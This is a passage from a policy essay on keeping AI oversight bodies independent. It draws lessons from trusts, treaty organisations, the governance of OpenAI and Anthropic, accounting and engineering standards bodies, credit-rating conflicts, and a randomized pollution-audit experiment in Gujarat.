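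Such firmness would help a safety trust whose later trustees came under pressure from industry, but it would hurt one whose founder had misjudged the technology. For example, if a deed written in 1990 had set up a trust to reduce the risks of "expert systems", then the leading commercial form of AI, its trustees might later have had to ask a judge whether they could work on neural networks. A broad purpose avoids this problem but gives future trustees more room to depart from the founder's intent. The protection also depends on attorneys general, who often have few staff to oversee thousands of charities.

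### The Metre Convention

Unlike the forms discussed so far, a treaty organisation does not depend on the courts and legislature of one country. The Metre Convention, for example, created one of the oldest treaty organisations that deals with technical standards. In the early 1870s France kept the standard metre and kilogram in its national archives, and other countries that used the metric system relied on copies. On 20 May 1875, 17 states signed the convention in Paris and agreed to own and maintain new standards together. More than 60 states now belong.

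The treaty divides the work among three bodies. Delegates of the member states meet in a General Conference, normally every four years, and vote on changes to the units. A committee of 18 experts, each from a different country, supervises the work between conferences. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures, a laboratory outside Paris, carries out the work. France hosts the Bureau, but a 1949 agreement gives it legal immunities there, so the French government cannot run it as a national laboratory.

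For more than a century, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder kept in a vault at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures. The vault had three locks, and the director of the Bureau, the president of the committee that oversees it and the French national archives each held one key, so none of them could reach the cylinder alone. In 2019 the member states replaced the cylinder with a definition based on a constant of nature. Any laboratory with good enough equipment can now produce a kilogram, so the standard would survive even if the Bureau closed.

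The treaty also requires a member to give a year's notice before leaving. A member that leaves loses its share of the common standards and the Bureau, so it cannot demand that the others sell the laboratory and pay it out.

The Bureau has an easier task than an AI oversight body would. Every country gains when its measurements agree with everyone else's, so none has a reason to deviate. With a limit on dangerous AI models, a state or company may profit by breaking it while others comply. The Bureau also has no power over companies. National laws require shopkeepers to use accurate scales, and national inspectors check them. For AI, the convention is a better precedent for shared test methods and reference data than for deciding who may release a model. An international laboratory could establish how to measure whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but each country would still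 have to decide what result was unacceptable.

### The OpenAI Foundation

Some AI developers have tried to put a safeguard inside the company instead. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and later put its commercial work in a subsidiary that the non-profit's board controlled. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but keeping him out would have left the non-profit in control of a company with hardly any staff.

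In October 2025 OpenAI turned its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model. Charity law helped secure these powers because it gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware authority over the non-profit's assets. They obtained safety commitments before allowing the restructuring.

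The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried doubts that the new arrangement is much stronger than the old one. According to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, he points out that nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on OpenAI's board. With the same people in both jobs, the Foundation is unlikely to overrule the company. Fried also thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if it got in the way of a share listing. The agreement at least requires OpenAI to ask someone outside the company.

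Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter take their main warning from the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors decided not to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever bypassed that decision in 2022 through a different contract, which gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. An AI developer's safety committee could face the same problem if it could veto the company's own releases but not a sale of the model to someone else.

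Gioino reports that only three companies have ever let the people responsible for protecting the company's mission overrule investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. This count seems too low, because Danish foundations have long controlled large companies with outside shareholders, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. But those foundations own large stakes in the companies, so unlike Anthropic's trustees, they share in the profits and losses.

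### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share, Class T, which has no claim on profits but lets the trustees elect some of the directors. In 2023 they could elect one of five directors and were due to gain the right to elect a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four of seven, and it kept that right when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes five trustee posts, one of which was vacant when the company filed its prospectus. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They have no financial stake in the company, and the prospectus gives them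 no authority over its strategy or daily management.

The listing created a rival source of control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the listing, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, enough to elect the three directors the trust does not choose. Public shareholders divide the other 49.9%, so they cannot outvote the founders when the founders agree. Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside investors, hold shares without ordinary voting rights.

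The trust therefore has considerable independence from outside investors, but its independence from the founders and staff is less certain. Fried had praised the earlier structure because a large enough majority of investors could abolish the trust, which he expected to keep the trustees from going too far. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new documents as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the final check on the trust now belongs largely to insiders. They know the company's safety problems better than investors do, but their careers and the value of their shares depend on its success. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which reduces this conflict of interest without removing it.

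A trust can also have the right to elect a majority of the board without having that majority in office. In early October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer, noted that one of the trust's four board seats was empty. This left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive able to break a tie. The trust could gain a majority by filling the seat.

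Anthropic's share structure provides for the founders' departure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the Class F share lapses once the number of founders in their holding company has been below three for 90 days. The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust should gain power as the founders leave. This is an unusual attempt to make a governance structure last, and it has not been tested yet.

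Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would not help if the company failed. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments, nearly all for computing, at roughly $900 billion over many years, with about $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. If Anthropic could not pay and went into liquidation, a bankruptcy trustee would take over from the board and sell the assets for the creditors. The Trust's Class T share would still let it elect directors, but they would no longer control the company, and the share carries no claim on the money from the sale. The OpenAI Foundation is better placed because it is a separate charity. If OpenAI failed, the Foundation could continue to make grants from any other assets it had, but it would lose its control over OpenAI's models, since that control comes through the company's board.

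## Who appoints and removes the people in charge

A company or government that cannot change an oversight body's charter may still be able to choose, replace or outvote the people who run the body. Rules on nomination, confirmation, terms of office, removal, voting and conflicts of interest each block one way of doing this, but interested parties have found ways around most of them. The record is unusually full in accounting because the body that writes most of the world's accounting standards changed its appointment rules twice under outside pressure.

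### How accounting standards left the profession's hands

Accounting standards determine how a company measures its profits and debts, so managers and auditors care a great deal about what the standards require. In 1973, professional accountancy bodies from nine countries set up the International Accounting Standards Committee in London. Its members were part-time volunteers who kept their jobs in accounting firms and companies. A standard needed three-quarters of the votes, and the committee often got them by allowing several ways to account for the same transaction. Gadinis describes the committee as a club during its first 25 years.

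The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, forced the first change. A foreign company that wanted to list in New York had to restate its results under US rules, and the committee hoped the SEC would accept international standards instead. The SEC refused as long as the people writing those standards had other employers. In negotiations in the late 1990s, many Europeans wanted a large board that represented countries and interests, while the SEC wanted a small board of independent experts. The SEC largely got its way because it controlled access to the most important market.

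In April 2001 a new International Accounting Standards Board took over, with 14 members, 12 of them full-time. The full-time members had to leave their firms and drew salaries from a foundation whose trustees appointed them. A committee led by the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, had picked the first trustees.

The new board was more independent of the accounting firms, but its trustees now chose their own successors and answered to no public authority. This became a political problem once the European Union required its listed companies to use the standards from 2005. European legislators complained that a private body was in effect writing European law. In 2007 the European Commission, the SEC, Japan's financial regulator and the international association of securities regulators proposed a Monitoring Board of public authorities. The financial crisis of 2008 made the demand more urgent, and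 the Monitoring Board began work in 2009. It approves the trustees, who appoint the standards board, so its power over the board's membership is less direct than the veto Gadinis describes.

More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards, according to Gadinis. The profession gave up control only when an outside authority could grant something the profession wanted, which was access to American investors in 2001 and continued legal recognition in Europe in 2009.

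### Nomination and confirmation

A party that both nominates and confirms a board's members can fill it with allies. If the two steps are split, a candidate must be acceptable to at least two parties. The accounting arrangement also limits governments' direct influence over the standards board, because a finance ministry that wants gentler rules for its banks can object to a trustee but cannot put a friendly banker on the board.

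A confirming body can only choose among the candidates it receives, so a nominator can keep sending people who suit its interests. Either side can also leave seats empty. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, a three-member body that hears appeals from dismissed federal employees, had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022 because presidents and the Senate did not fill its seats. It kept its legal powers but could not decide appeals. A charter can reduce this risk by letting members stay until their successors arrive, or by letting a second appointer fill a seat after a deadline.

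Some bodies let their members choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do. This protects the members from companies and governments, but if the group drifts from its purpose, outsiders have no regular way to correct it.

### Length and staggering of terms

Long terms let a member outlast a hostile minister or chief executive. Staggered terms, which end in different years, stop a new appointer from replacing everyone at once. If the terms are evenly staggered, a new appointer needs a little over half of one term to gain a majority. The Federal Reserve has seven governors with 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years, so a president who relied on expiring terms alone would need about eight years to appoint four of them.

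Presidents usually fill more seats than this because most governors leave early for other work. An appointer can also make appointments sooner by offering a member a better job or, where the charter allows it, adding seats. Renewable terms are another weakness because a member who hopes for a second term has a reason to please the appointer towards the end of the first. A single long term removes this incentive, but the board then loses its most experienced members when their terms end.

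### Grounds for removal

Limits on removal stop an appointer from dismissing someone for a decision it dislikes. The trustees of the international accounting board, for example, can dismiss a member for poor performance, misbehaviour or incapacity, but not simply for an unwelcome vote.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects US auditors, shows what happens without such protection. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron scandal, and allowed the SEC to remove its members only for stated causes. The Supreme Court struck down that restriction in 2010. The SEC dismissed the board's chair in 2021, a few months after a new president took office, and the next permanent chair resigned in 2025 at the request of a new SEC chairman. SEC commissioners have also lost their protection from removal by the president since *Trump v. Slaughter*, so the board, which Congress had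 shielded with two layers of protection, is now quite close to presidential control.

Protecting board members from dismissal also does little when someone can put pressure on the whole institution. In October 2008, with European banks in serious trouble, the European Commission prepared to override the rule that made banks value certain assets at current market prices. The accounting foundation's trustees let the standards board skip its usual public consultation, and the board relaxed the rule within days. The Commission's threat to stop using the standard was enough to get the change, and nobody had to dismiss a board member.

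An appointer can also change how many votes a decision needs. In 1990, after lobbying by company executives, the foundation that oversees the US accounting standards board raised the requirement from four votes out of seven to five. Executives could then block a new rule by persuading three members instead of four. The foundation went back to four votes in 2002, after Enron collapsed. A charter that protects members but lets the appointer change the voting threshold lacks an important safeguard.

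### Balance rules

Committees that write technical standards usually need people from the industry, because few others know the products. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) tries to keep industry from dominating these committees. It accredits other organisations that write standards, and approves their work as American National Standards if they follow its procedures, which include open participation, written replies to objections and a right of appeal.

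Under ANSI's balance rule, a committee sorts its members into interest categories, typically producers, users and people with a general interest. The usual test for a safety standard is that no category has more than a third of the seats. For other standards, no category may have a majority.

A safety committee of 12 might need two-thirds of the votes cast to pass a standard, which is a common threshold. Producers can hold at most four seats. If all four oppose a stricter standard and the other eight support it, it passes with exactly two-thirds. But if one of the eight abstains, the vote is seven to four, or 64%, and the standard fails. The cap therefore prevents producers from passing a standard alone, but they can still block one unless every other member votes for it. Users and consumer groups often lack the money to send people to every meeting, so their absence can decide the result.

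Membership categories can also mislead, because a consultant who earns most of her income from manufacturers may sit as a general-interest member. ANSI prohibits dominance by any single interest but requires a test for it only if an affected party complains in writing, so a committee that has excluded its critics may never be tested.

A cap on votes has to apply at every stage where a standard can fail. In 1980, steel companies avoided balance rules entirely. The National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code most US states use, was considering whether to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wiring. A technical panel had approved the proposal, but it still needed a vote at the annual meeting, where any member could take part. Makers of steel conduit recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and it failed by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the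 Supreme Court upheld an antitrust verdict against the largest US producer of steel conduit, even though the companies had broadly kept to the association's voting rules.

### Conflict rules and the Hydrolevel case

Even a balanced committee can be misused if one or two members can speak in its name. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler code that most US states had written into law by the 1970s. The code requires a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water falls too low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices. In early 1971 a smaller company, Hydrolevel, won over one of McDonnell & Miller's major customers with a version that included a short time delay.

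John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and they worked out a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. McDonnell & Miller sent the letter in April 1971. ASME's staff passed it to Hardin as chairman, and he drafted the reply. Because ASME classed the reply as an unofficial communication, the full committee did not have to approve it. The reply, sent on ASME's letterhead, implied that a time delay was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

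Hardin worked for a boiler insurer, not a manufacturer, so a balance rule would have counted him as a check on companies like McDonnell & Miller. By the time Hydrolevel complained in 1972, James had become chairman of the subcommittee. According to later accounts, he stayed out of its discussion of the complaint but helped word the reply. Recusal gives little protection if the person with the conflict can still influence the text.

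Hydrolevel sued, and later went out of business. ASME argued that it had neither known about the scheme nor gained from it. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against ASME. It held that a standards body is liable under antitrust law when people who appear to act with its authority misuse that authority to harm a competitor. It reasoned that ASME's reputation had given the letter its force and that ASME was best placed to prevent such abuse. In dissent, Justice Lewis Powell thought this unfair to non-profit bodies that rely on volunteers and could face ruinous damages.

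ASME changed its procedures after the affair became public. More than one person must now review each interpretation, ASME publishes its interpretations, and volunteers must accept a conflict-of-interest policy. These rules make a private arrangement harder because other people see the question and the answer. In 2004 Congress partly met Powell's concern by limiting the damages a standards body can face, provided it notifies the government of its work and has open, balanced procedures with a right of appeal. The limit does not cover the companies that take part.

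**Waiting periods.** Conflict rules that end on a member's last day in office do not cover any job the member takes next. In 2015 Brian Sweet left the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board for KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, and took confidential information about which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Others at the board leaked later inspection lists. KPMG staff used the lists to improve audit files before the inspectors arrived, and in 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty.

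A required wait of a year or two between working for the regulator and working for industry would have made Sweet's information much less useful. Companies can get around such a rule by hiring the person as a consultant or by waiting until the period ends. The rule can also make it harder to recruit people with rare skills, since they may refuse a post that would keep them out of their profession afterwards. Paying them during the waiting period would help.

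### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a self-regulator, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, for the most capable AI models. They are modeling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US brokers. Those brokers fund FINRA, and the SEC supervises it.

Thomas (2026), who proposed a federally supervised AI regulator of this type in April 2026, writes that Google adopted the structure in June and that Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own version in July. Days later, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering one under the SEC. According to Fortune (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency that Congress has expressly allowed to hand powers to self-regulators and supervise them. *Google, OpenAI,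 Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to go ahead without government oversight and launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The companies had not announced a launch by early December 2026, so the body still appeared to be only a plan. Its enforcement powers were also unsettled.

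The three companies also signed a separate, voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, along with Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls. President Trump told reporters that "They're going to be policing each other" (quoted in Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

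In December each signatory agreed to form a safety monitoring team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

The accord calls for companies to hire auditors, while the Standards Authority is meant to decide who is qualified. If both timetables hold, the companies will probably choose their auditors before the Authority publishes any qualifications. Each company also decides who sits on its board committee, even if the committee is independent of the company's managers.

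### FINRA's board

FINRA's rules require governors from outside the industry, called public governors, to outnumber those from inside it. Governors serve staggered three-year terms. The board appoints the public governors. Brokerage firms elect some of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium and large firms. The SEC can remove a governor for serious misconduct and must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, but it does not choose the governors.

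Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* of "composition drift" even under these rules. Public governors can acquire conflicts of interest, so the board may move away from public priorities even if the number of public seats stays the same. A majority of public governors is therefore useful only if someone keeps checking that they are independent of the industry, and at FINRA the board plays a large part in selecting them.

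### Four proposals for AI

Hassabis called for an AI watchdog whose board would have a majority of independent members and include winners of the Turing Award in computer science, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Developers would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and would later have to pass the tests before selling in the United States. The watchdog could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry, according to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). These powers would make control of the board very valuable to the companies.

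Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a more limited body that would judge whether a developer had given a checkable public answer about who can stop a dangerous system, and publish its verdict. It would not write standards or test models. Their term sheet is still the most specific of the four on who holds office.

| Control rule | Standards Authority plan | Hassabis | Nguyen and colleagues | Rosenbacke and colleagues |
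|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The founding companies' working group is considering candidates | None reported | No appointer named | No appointer named; members choose the chair |
| Terms | None reported | None reported | None given | Fixed at three years, not staggered |
| Removal | None reported | None reported | None given | Only by a majority of the other members |
| Limits on one interest | None reported | Most of the board independent | Seats for allied governments and public-interest groups | No seats for laboratories or funds under judgement; no contributor above 20% of funding |
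| Conflicts and waiting periods | None reported | None reported | Conflict rules, so that evaluators do not treat the job as a step towards an AI company | Pay from a pooled fund; a waiting period for a separate team of supervisors inside laboratories |

The Standards Authority resembles the accounting committee of 1973 because the companies it would judge are choosing its first leaders. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese account of The Information's report, names several people under discussion for chief executive, chair or scientific adviser. They include former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluator METR. The organisers had not approached everyone on the list.

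Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules would raise questions about some of the candidates. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about the post of chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He was a partner at the venture capital firm a16z before he advised the White House on AI from January 2025 to June 2026. A one-year waiting period after government service would rule him out until mid-2027. Strict rules would exclude many of the people who understand the technology best, but the Authority could still use them as non-voting advisers.

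Hassabis's majority-independent board is an improvement on this, if somebody other than the companies decides who counts as independent. A scientist distinguished enough to win a Turing Award may still not be independent. Yann LeCun, for example, won the 2018 award while he was chief AI scientist at Facebook.

Nguyen and colleagues doubt that board composition can solve the problem. They would separate the people who define "safe" from those who build testing tools and those who test models, so that whoever captured one group would not control the others. They would also keep industry money from the people who write the definitions. But they would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, which revives the Europeans' argument from the 1990s for a representative board. Such members can give the body legitimacy abroad, but they may feel obliged to vote as their sponsors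 wish. One solution is to let these governments and groups nominate members who serve fixed terms and cannot take instructions.

The term sheet from Rosenbacke and colleagues has the strongest protection against outside dismissal. On a board of seven, removing a member would require four of the other six to agree, and no company or minister would have a vote. But the sheet does not limit the grounds for removal, so a majority could expel a dissenter. It also does not name who appoints the members. If they all start together, whoever appoints them could replace the whole board when their terms end after three years. Giving the first members terms of one, two and three years could fix this.

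### Could it shut out smaller rivals?

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers in September 2026 of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. His worry has some basis in the plan. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, would probably be outside the first round of evaluations but might have to meet the Authority's standards later. They could then be subject to rules their competitors wrote without them. A test that Google could easily afford could also keep a smaller company out of the market.

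Supporters can reply that the rules would apply only above a threshold of capability, so most small developers would never face them. To reduce the cost for those that do, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest shared supervisory services and rules proportionate to capability. They concede that this would narrow the gap but not close it, and add that the laboratories being judged must not write the rules. FINRA reserves seats for small firms, which is a partial precedent for giving small developers representation.

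The reply is convincing on cost but much less so on control. According to 李, the Authority itself would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, so its founders could set the threshold where it would most hurt a rival. Antitrust law gives them some reason to be careful. Courts have partly shielded self-regulators in the securities industry from antitrust claims because the SEC supervises them, so a body without government oversight could not rely on that defence. An excluded company could sue the Authority and its founders, as Hydrolevel sued ASME, but the Supreme Court's ruling in that case came 11 years after the misleading letter. Seats for smaller and open-model developers, a published threshold and a quick appeal to people outside the founding companies would protect a rival while it was still in business.

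## Who pays the inspector and who chooses the inspector

Rules on appointment and removal do not protect inspectors who need repeat business from the company they inspect. Under the White House accord of September 2026, for example, each AI developer hires its own auditor and can presumably hire a different one next time. Economists call it "issuer-pays" when a party chooses and pays the judge of its own work. The name comes from the bond market, where issuers pay the agencies that grade their bonds.

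### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an agency's estimate of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Historically, investments with the top grade, AAA, had expected losses below 0.05%, according to the *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010) at a US Senate hearing on the agencies. Investors used to pay for ratings, but Moody's began charging the issuers of the debt in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. By the early 2000s, much of the agencies' growth came from investment banks, which bundled home loans into securities and needed high grades to sell them.

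Letting a company choose its inspector can inflate grades even if every inspector is honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bundle of mortgages deserves a BBB, and that each of three rating agencies independently has a 20% chance of grading it too high by mistake. A bank that asks one agency gets an inflated grade 20% of the time. If it asks all three and publishes only the best grade, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Agencies that grade too high more often then win more business, which gives their rivals a reason to loosen their own methods.

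In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) modelled this market with agencies that understate risk to win business, issuers that buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors who take ratings at face value. In the 2012 version, they found that two competing agencies can serve investors worse than one, because issuers can shop for the more favourable rating.

US rules barred many institutions from buying securities without a good rating, so issuers needed one even if investors distrusted the agency for inflating its grades. The law professor John Coffee called these ratings "regulatory licenses" in Senate testimony, and Coffee (2008) argued that issuers would keep paying for them even if everyone knew they were inflated. The same could happen in AI if a law required developers to obtain a certificate but let them choose who issued it.

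Levin quoted emails that show this pressure. An S&P analyst complained that staff had to "massage" the numbers on risky mortgages "to preserve market share". A Merrill Lynch banker agreed to Moody's fee on the understanding that the two firms would look for "some middle ground with respect to the ratings", though Moody's replied that its analysis did not depend on its fees. The agencies later downgraded to junk 93% of the AAA subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 and 91% of those issued in 2007.

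Fees were not the only cause of the errors in the ratings of mortgage securities. The agencies also had little data on the new types of mortgage, and many loans rested on fraudulent information. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) isolates the effect of fees more clearly, using ratings from the 1970s. Before 1974, when only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P to the same bonds. The gap disappeared after S&P began to charge issuers too. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which is small compared with the errors in the ratings of mortgage securities.

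Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after agencies started charging issuers, they became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies that investors paid. Perhaps issuers shared more information with an agency they had hired. Investors can also bias the ratings they pay for, since a client who already owns a bond wants it to look safe. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports evidence of this bias, although scrutiny by sophisticated investors reduced it. Changing who pays may therefore only change which party the rater favors.

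Bolton and colleagues recommend that issuers pay before they learn their rating and that agencies publish every rating they produce. An issuer could still ask several agencies for ratings but could not hide the low ones. In 2010 Congress considered a stronger remedy, in which a public body would assign an agency to each complex security. Congress told the SEC to study the idea and adopt it unless another system would serve investors better, as Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains. The SEC's report of December 2012 described three options and recommended a roundtable, according to a note by the law firm Orrick. The SEC held the roundtable in 2013 but never set up an assignment system, so issuers still choose their rating agencies.

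### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat tested assigning auditors to plants, though for pollution audits. Since 1996 certain plants have had to submit a yearly audit, and they originally hired and paid the auditors themselves. An audit firm could lose its certificate for a false report and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

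Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment that began in 2009. It covered all 473 plants subject to audits by private firms in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and randomly selected 233 for a new one with four changes:

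1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned more (52,500 rupees) and the least accurate earned less (35,000).

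Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat checks in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

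Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but repeat checks found that 59% did. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned them to than at those under the old system, so better auditors do not explain the result.

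About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% reduction. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily have been due to chance. The dirtiest plants cleaned up most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where a reading was just over the limit. A few very dirty plants under the old system also raised the estimated reduction, which is only 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped.

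### Which changes mattered, and would they work for AI?

The researchers tested the four changes as one package, so they could not measure what each contributed. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, a central pool would not stop them from seeking lenient ones. If nobody repeated the measurements, an assigned auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the readings, or take a bribe. The experiment therefore supports a pooled fund only when combined with assignment and checks.

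Gujarat's regulator approved the main changes in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the study. Plants now pay a fixed price and software assigns the auditors. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment but leave audit fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules do not address conflicts arising from how auditors are paid. It also reports that nearly half the posts at state pollution boards were vacant, so even an honest report might not lead to a penalty.

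The result would be harder to repeat with AI. A pollution auditor measures a known substance against a fixed limit. Nobody has a settled way to measure how dangerous a frontier model is, so two careful evaluators may disagree, and a lenient one is harder to spot. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but so few organisations can test a frontier model that a developer could build close relationships with all of them. Evaluators may need months to learn a developer's systems, which is a reason to assign them for several years at a time. Gujarat's plants cleaned up because they feared the regulator, but an accurate report on an AI model may have no legal consequences.

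Repeat checks could be easier for AI models than for industrial plants, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second team to test, while a plant's emissions change from day to day. The finding about audit firms also seems likely to apply to AI. If the same firm reports differently depending on who chooses and pays it, a developer's choice of a respected evaluator is weak evidence that the evaluation will be strict.

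### Four ways to separate payment from choice

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) looks at several existing arrangements as possible models for AI. Four of them make industry pay while limiting its choice of reviewer.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who decides how much | Who chooses the reviewer |
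|---|---|---|---|
| US audit overseer (PCAOB) | Listed companies and securities brokers | The overseer, with the SEC's approval | The overseer uses its own inspectors |
| US drug review | Drug companies | Congress, after talks between the regulator and industry | The regulator uses its own staff |
| UK skilled-person review | The financial firm under review | Depends on the reviewer's contract | The regulator, or the firm with the regulator's approval |
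| Health Effects Institute | The US government and the motor industry | The funders | The institute's own committees |

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) charges most of its costs to the clients of the audit firms it inspects. A company that does not pay faces legal action, and an audit firm cannot reduce the board's income by complaining about an inspection. The fee pays for checks on auditors' work, much like the repeat checks in Gujarat, but the original conflict of interest remains because companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

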